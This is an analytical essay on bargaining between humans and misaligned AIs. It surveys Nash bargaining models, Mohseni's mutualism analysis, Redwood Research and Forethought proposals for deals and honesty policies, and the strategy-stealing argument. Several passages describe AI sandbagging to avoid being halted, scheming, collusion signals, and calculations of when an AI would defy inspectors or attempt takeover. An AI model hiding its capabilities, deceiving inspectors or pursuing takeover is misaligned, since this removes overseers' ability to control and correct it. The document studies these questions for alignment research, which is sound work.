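The model also assumes that people recognise bad behaviour in a test. That is reasonable if the task is to write a proof that a computer can check, but doubtful if it is to plan a company's strategy for the next ten years. A much better reasoner might misbehave in ways that its testers mistook for good work, and the testers would need something like debate to detect this.

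## Deals and bargaining between unequal reasoners

A misaligned AI that fails its tests may still have something people want, such as knowledge of security holes or of sabotage by other AIs. People could try to buy this from the AI instead of simply refusing to deploy it. The bargaining model of war identifies the deals that both sides would prefer to fighting, but not which of them they would agree on. Economists often predict the agreed deal with a formula John Nash published in 1950.

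### The Nash bargaining solution

Suppose humans and an AI can divide 100 units if they agree. If they don't, each side gets only its disagreement point, d_H for the humans and d_A for the AI. Nash's solution is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over these amounts. The *asymmetric* version also gives each side a bargaining weight, p for the AI and 1 − p for the humans, and maximises

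(u_H − d_H)^(1−p) × (u_A − d_A)^p,

where u_H and u_A are the payoffs from the deal. If every unit is worth the same to both sides, each gets its disagreement point plus its weight times whatever is left over. With disagreement points of 20 each, 60 units are left over, and with equal weights each side ends up with 50.

Better reasoning can enter this formula in two places. If the AI is a better negotiator, its weight might rise to 0.8, and the humans would get 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 32. If it is better at planning for a breakdown in talks, the weights might stay equal while the disagreement points changed to 40 for the AI and 5 for the humans, who would then get 5 + 0.5 × 55 = 32.5. These cases are hard to tell apart from the final split alone, but they need different remedies. Hiring a skilled negotiator would help the humans in the first case, but in the second they would do better to spend the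 money on defences.

The formula also assumes that both sides know what they would get without a deal. Suppose the humans would get 20 without one, but the AI persuades them that they would get only 5. If the AI's weight is 0.9, the formula gives them 5 + 0.1 × 75 = 12.5, which is less than they would get by refusing. An ideal player would never accept that, but the untrained buyer in the grocery experiment did something very similar when it paid more than its own limit.

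### When trade stops protecting humans

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses the asymmetric Nash solution to ask whether trade could keep humans well off alongside a far more capable AI. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that leaves both partners better off than without each other.

In the model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. A share x gives humans a payoff of 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive their resources are. Before AI, humans had everything and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If AI makes their resources 10 times as productive, a 10% share gives them the same payoff.

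The AI's *independence*, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep if humans contributed nothing. Suppose the AI doesn't care about humans at all, and κ is the output it can get from all the resources with human help. By taking everything and doing without humans, it gets θκ. By leaving humans a share x that is large enough to keep them working, it gets (1 − x)κ. It gains from trade only if

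(1 − x)κ > θκ, or x < 1 − θ.

Trade alone can leave humans better off than before only while the AI's independence is below 90%, because they need more than 10% of the resources to gain. This assumes that a 10% share is enough to keep them working. At 95% independence, the AI would give up at most 5% of the resources, and the human payoff would fall to 0.39. The AI's capability κ cancels out of this condition, so greater capability makes the AI a worse trading partner only if it also makes humans less necessary.

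Humans may also have leverage from the damage they could do if bargaining failed. If the AI would lose a fraction γ of κ to that damage, it will give up as much as 1 − θ + γ to reach a deal. With 95% independence and γ = 10%, the limit rises from 5% to 15%, which is enough. But if humans can destroy only a fixed amount, γ shrinks as the AI produces more. Once the AI is ten times as productive, γ is 1% and the limit is 6%. Mohseni doesn't count a relationship that rests only on this threat as mutualism, because the AI would be better off if humans didn't exist.

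These limits are the most the AI would accept, and humans may get much less. Suppose humans need a 5% share to keep working and would get half their pre-AI payoff, about 0.32, if bargaining failed. An AI with nearly all the bargaining weight would give them little more than the 5%, even if it depended on them completely. They would accept this without a fight because their payoff would be about 0.39, which is more than 0.32, but they would be far worse off than before AI.

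This happens because the AI still exists if humans refuse a deal, and it may outbid them for land, energy and materials. The disagreement point is therefore worse for humans than life before AI may have been. Mohseni tried about 16,000 combinations of settings. In 62% of them, some division would have left both sides better off than they would be without each other, but an AI with no concern for humans agreed to one in only 37%. The difference came from the AI's bargaining power. Both figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so neither is a probability.

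The model also predicts better outcomes for humans when it treats them as a single bargainer. If several groups can supply what the AI needs, it can deal with whichever group accepts the least, and competition pushes every group down to its disagreement point. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of people control the supply of something the AI can't do without. Those people stay better off than before AI until the AI is 92% independent. The other 95% are already worse off at 50% independence unless the AI cares about them a good deal, because Mohseni assumes they have less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict.

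### How much the AI would have to care

Once the AI needs nothing from humans and has nothing to fear from them, they depend on its goodwill. Mohseni measures this by α, the weight the AI puts on the human payoff, with 1 − α on its own output. Leaving humans the 10% they need costs a fully independent AI 0.1κ in output and gives them a payoff of 0.63. That is worthwhile for the AI only if

0.63α > 0.1κ(1 − α).

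The alignment required therefore rises with capability:

| AI's capability κ | Minimum α under any bargaining rule | α needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

The figures in the last column are higher because an AI with all the bargaining power chooses the share itself. It gives humans more resources only while it values the next unit more in human hands than in its own, and each extra unit helps humans less than the one before.

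The individual figures mean little, since they change with the units used to measure the two payoffs. The upward trend is more robust, but it depends on the AI having what Mohseni calls insatiable goals, meaning that as it becomes more capable, extra resources become ever more valuable to it relative to their value to humans. If human productivity s grew as fast as κ, the last column would stay at 0.73. An AI whose goals were easy to satisfy wouldn't need near-perfect alignment either.

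### Optimal play on both sides

Mohseni models an AI far more capable than humans, but both sides in the model still play optimally. The model represents the AI's superiority only through parameters that give it a larger bargaining weight, more independence, and less to lose if the talks fail. The humans never misjudge these parameters or agree to a deal they have misunderstood.

How well the humans reason matters in Mohseni's account of *sandbagging*, in which an AI hides how capable it is. Suppose humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and an AI values being allowed to continue at 10. If evaluators detect the deception 60% of the time, hiding is worth 4 on average, so the AI hides its ability if it loses less than 4 by doing so. An aligned AI that wants to continue does the same, so hiding isn't evidence of misalignment. The humans in the model know that a low score proves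 little, and they let low scorers continue only because highly capable AIs are rare. People who believed the scores would also let low scorers continue at first, but they would keep doing so after highly capable AIs had become common, when ideal players would have started halting some of the low scorers.

Humans in the model can halt AI development before the AI becomes independent, and they do so if they expect worse terms later, as in the earlier example of growing power. Mohseni points out that a promise of good terms would have to bind an AI that may later be able to outthink whoever enforces it, and recommends setting up such commitments while humans still have leverage. This is the only time the AI's superior reasoning comes up directly.

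Partial alignment doesn't necessarily help. In Mohseni's worked example, humans halt development at a loss to both sides in 65% of cases if the AI doesn't care about them, and in 86% if it partly does (α = 0.8). The more caring AI gives them a better deal in the first period, so they have more to lose by continuing. The problem disappears only when α is close to 1.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) drops the assumption that bargainers reach an equilibrium. It describes two AIs that can each commit to a bargaining program before knowing what the other has done. One program might demand everything if it can prove that the other side will give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. If the two sides misjudge each other, they can lock in demands that add up to more than there is to divide.

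*A high-level model of AI bargaining* covers conflict between AIs and assumes that each can make its commitments fully believable. Humans have no program for an AI to examine, but it might predict them well enough to risk a final demand. Suppose the two sides are dividing 100 units, and the AI thinks the humans are 90% likely to accept a final demand for 90 of them. If they refuse, it gets nothing. It expects 81 units from making the demand and 50 from proposing an even split, so it makes the demand, despite a 10% chance of a conflict that neither side wants.

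### What an early misaligned AI could sell

An AI that needs nothing from humans has little reason to bargain, so most proposals for deals concern earlier, weaker systems. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) considers AIs that secretly work against their developers but have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future.

Such an AI could demonstrate that it is misaligned, reveal security holes, or disclose the signals that AIs use to collude. It could also stop sabotaging safety research. In return, the developers would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The foundation would keep most of the money invested until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the bargain.

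The AI might accept a deal because its alternatives are poor. Its developers will soon replace it, and its successor may want something quite different, especially if they change the training data. It can negotiate with people now, but not with a successor that doesn't exist yet.

Both sides could gain from a deal. Suppose humans have a 60% chance of keeping control of the future, and the AI's help would raise this to 80%. Without a deal, the AI can expect 1% of the future's resources. In return for its help, humans promise it a share y if they stay in control, and the AI thinks they will keep this promise with probability t. The AI gains from the deal if 0.8ty is more than 0.01. Humans gain if 0.8(1 − y) is more than 0.6, which is true for any share below 25%.

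An AI that trusted humans completely would accept any offer above 1.25%. If it thought there was only a 10% chance that they would honour the deal, it would want 12.5%, and if it thought the chance was below 5%, no offer within humans' means would be enough. Raising the offer can therefore make up for a lot of mistrust, although Redwood Research warns that a very generous offer may be harder to believe.

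#### Payment, takeover and inspection

*A very simple model of AI dealmaking* adds the possibility that the AI breaks the deal and still gets paid. In a simplified version, an AI that complies gets its reward if humans keep their word and don't wrongly accuse it of cheating. An AI that defies them gets what it wants if its takeover succeeds. If the takeover fails but nobody notices the attempt, it can still collect the reward. Let τ be the chance that a takeover succeeds, d the chance that inspectors detect a failed attempt, and f the chance that they wrongly accuse an AI that complied. Compliance is better for the AI if

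t(1 − f) > τ + t(1 − τ)(1 − d).

With a 5% rate of false accusations, the AI has to put at least this much trust in the offer:

| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Inspectors catch 80% of failed attempts | Inspectors catch 30% of failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 13% | 31% |
| 50% | 59% | 83% |
| 90% | 97% | No offer is enough |

A credible offer of a reward for compliance can make defiance more attractive to an AI. Suppose inspectors wrongly accuse 30% of compliant AIs but catch only 15% of failed takeovers, and a takeover has a 10% chance of success. A compliant AI then collects the reward 70% of the time, while a defiant one collects it 0.9 × 0.85 = 76.5% of the time and takes over another 10% of the time. Only very bad inspectors would have these error rates, but inspectors might be that bad if the AI reasons far better than they do and can make sabotage look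 more honest than honest work.

The full model also allows for habits an AI picks up from human writing, such as reluctance to break a promise. The choice rule resembles quantal response with an added bias towards keeping promises. This bias affects the AI's choices less the harder it optimises for its goals, so a near-ideal AI would respond almost entirely to the payoffs.

Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus a way to object to tasks it disliked, with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. The model took the offer more than 75% of the time, and they donated $4,000. But the money made no more difference than the chance to take its objection to Fish, who works on the welfare of Anthropic's models. This suggests the model valued being heard at least as much as the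 donation, though a later model with more definite goals might respond differently.

### The strategy-stealing argument

An AI has good reason to doubt any offer. It can't sue its developers, and they choose most of what it sees. *Strategy stealing argument against AI dealmaking* (2025) sets out a case that honest deals are impossible in principle:

1. For every honest offer, there is a fake one that looks exactly the same to the AI.
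2. Because the AI can't tell them apart, it behaves the same way in response to both.
3. The fake costs less, since nobody has to pay.
4. If two strategies produce the same behaviour, rational humans choose the cheaper one.

So rational humans never make an honest offer. An AI that can follow this reasoning and is convinced that the humans are rational ignores all offers, so fake offers fail too.

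Suppose the AI's cooperation is worth 10 to humans and an honest payment costs them 4. Cooperating costs the AI 1, and the payment is worth 4 to it. The humans' payoff comes first:

| | AI cooperates | AI ignores the offer |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest offer** | 6, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Fake offer** | 10, −1 | 0, 0 |

Humans never do worse by faking, so an AI that realises this ignores the offer. Both sides then get 0 when they could have had 6 and 3. The humans would be better off if the AI were more gullible. They would also be better off if it believed they were too scrupulous to lie, because it would then cooperate.

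#### Fakes that don't look real

The first premise is the easiest to attack. A commenter quotes the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a single misplaced "the" in an instruction about emails made a scenario look fake. Someone who invents a share agreement probably hasn't done the legal work behind a real one and may leave out details a lawyer would include.

The AI can make honesty the better choice for humans without spotting every fake. If it recognises a fraction r of fakes and accepts whatever looks genuine, faking is worth 10(1 − r) to humans, while an honest offer is worth 6. Humans therefore do better by being honest once the AI recognises more than 40% of fakes. The AI's superior reasoning then helps both sides, because it gives humans a selfish reason to tell the truth. But excessive suspicion would undo much of this benefit. If the AI also dismissed half of all honest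 offers, honesty would be worth only 3, and the AI would have to recognise more than 70% of fakes to keep honesty the better choice.

The third premise is also doubtful, because faking convincingly can be difficult and risky. The AI might ask to speak to someone whose writing style it knows well, or quietly do bad work if it suspects a trick. In the example, faking is no longer worthwhile once the effort and risk reduce the faker's payoff by more than 4.

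#### Reputation

The fourth premise treats the deal as a one-off. If later AIs find out about a fake offer and refuse all further offers, humans gain 10 once instead of 6 each time. Honesty is better for humans if each deal counts for more than 40% as much as the one before, which is a weak condition.

A reputation for keeping deals may not stop humans from cheating on a much larger final deal. Suppose that deal is worth 1,000 to humans and paying the AI would cost them 400. Cheating would save them the 400, and they would have no future trade to lose. An AI that foresees this will trust them with small deals but not with the large one, which matters most. Developers also choose the training data from which later AIs would learn about earlier deals, so they might be able to hide their cheating.

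#### Contracts with people the AI trusts

Salib and Goldstein propose solving the enforcement problem by giving AIs legal rights. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025) suggests an approach that doesn't require such rights, based on an idea that came out of a discussion with Gabriel Weil. The AI names people it trusts, and the developer signs an ordinary contract with each of them. These people publicly recommend that the AI cooperate, and the developer must pay them if it does. They promise to spend the money as the AI wishes.

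Courts can enforce the contract but not that last promise, so the AI has to rely on the people it named. It can reduce the risk by naming several people. If five people each have an independent 20% chance of keeping the money, the chance that all five do is about 1 in 3,000.

The AI still has to know that the contracts exist, which is hard if its developers filter everything it reads and easier if it can browse the internet and hold video calls with the people concerned. In the discussion of the proposal, its author accepts that the freedom that makes an offer believable also makes an AI harder to monitor. Controls that protect people from a misaligned AI therefore also make it harder to bargain with.

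#### Honesty policies

In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025), Lukas Finnveden suggests that companies decide in advance when they will tell AIs the truth. They would never fake the kinds of deal they might later want to make for real. They would also choose a string of text and never lie to an AI when it is present. They would compensate AIs that had harmed their own interests by helping people, especially AIs that someone had deceived.

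Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* turns this into rules that a company could adopt. A pair of special tags would mark statements that the company guarantees are honest. The company would block all but a few authorised staff from using the tags, log each use, and publish a quarterly report. There are two exceptions. The tags may appear around false statements in the text a model first trains on, so that the model can read realistic discussions of the policy. Testers may also misuse the tags with a model that has learned not to trust them.

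The tags could make a large difference. Suppose an AI sees 49 fake offers for every real one, because researchers so often test it with invented scenarios. Without tags, it should think that an offer has a 2% chance of being real. If every real offer carries the tags and only one fake in a thousand does, the chance that a tagged offer is real is

1 / (1 + 49 × 0.001), or about 95%.

The AI first has to believe the policy exists, though, and a developer could train it to believe in one that didn't. Forethought suggests that adopting a policy early would produce years of public discussion, which would be much harder to fake than a single document. A policy would also limit research, because researchers learn a lot about AIs by putting them in made-up situations, and they would have to give up experiments that looked too much like a genuine offer.

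### Who can take advantage of whom

Humans and a misaligned AI would have very different weaknesses in a negotiation. Humans control what the AI sees and, usually, what it remembers. Redwood Research points out that an AI that enters negotiations may reveal its misalignment, fail to get a deal, and then forget the conversation while the humans act on what they learned. Even an AI that negotiates brilliantly can do little about this if it doesn't know whether the negotiation is real.

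The AI may understand a deal better than the people who wrote it. Transformer gives the example of a $5,000 reward for each piece of evidence that an AI has schemed in the past. An AI could respond by scheming, keeping the evidence and selling it. Limiting the reward to scheming before a set date would close this loophole, but only if the people writing the deal noticed it.

A long-term deal also gives the AI time to manipulate the people who will judge its conduct or hold its money. One critic of the proposal for contracts with trusted people worries that payment would go to whichever models were best at manipulating humans, and thinks we have very little chance of bargaining successfully with such systems. This view seems too pessimistic about small, simple deals, which give an AI few opportunities for manipulation, but reasonable for a complicated agreement that runs for decades.

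Humans could have AIs negotiate for them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models haggled on behalf of employees over items such as a snowboard and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. But haggling over used goods is an easy test. An AI negotiator, like any AI adviser, might also be misaligned.

Each side's advantage also makes that side harder to trust. Humans who can fake anything have trouble proving that an offer is real, and an AI that can outwit anyone has the same trouble showing that its proposal contains no trap. Suppose a proposal looks worth 10 to humans but might contain a hidden clause that would leave them 20 worse off than having no deal. They should refuse if they think the chance of such a clause is above one in three, even if the proposal is actually safe.

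### Barriers on three sides

In April 2026 Alexa Pan, who studies dealmaking at Redwood Research, published a taxonomy of the barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs. It has three groups: too little to gain, the AI's doubts about humans, and humans' doubts about the AI. The value of a deal depends roughly on the potential gain multiplied by each side's trust in the other, so a generous offer can make up for weak credibility, but if any factor is zero, the others can't make up for it.

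There may be too little to gain from a deal because the people who can talk to the AI aren't entitled to offer what it wants. A company, for example, can't promise it a share of humanity's future. If AI improves very quickly, there may also be only a brief period in which both sides would want to trade, between the time when developers can control the system without a deal and the time when they can no longer offer it enough.

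Pan is fairly optimistic that an AI could overcome its doubts about an offer. An AI that does AI research inside a company needs mostly true beliefs about the field to be useful, including about how well people can implant false beliefs. It could then judge whether faking the evidence for an offer would cost more than honouring it. It can also set aside the possibility that everything it sees is false, because nothing it does would help in that case. But methods for implanting beliefs are improving, and Pan suggests that developers consider holding back some of that research so that AIs they want to trade with can still recognise the truth. Even a real payment may not reassure the AI if people could later confiscate it.

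Humans' doubts are harder to overcome when the deal is for work they can't check. It may take months or years to tell whether an AI's safety research was honest. An AI might work honestly anyway if it overestimated humans' ability to check its work. But an AI that knows enough about AI research to recognise a genuine offer probably also knows which kinds of work humans can't check, which makes it harder for them to trust it.

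Pan prefers deals that both sides can complete quickly. The AI might give people evidence of its own misalignment that they can check at once, in return for a payment they can't take back. A promise not to attempt a takeover is worth much less. Nearly every copy of the AI would have to keep it for a long time, and people might discover a breach only when it was too late to withhold the payment.
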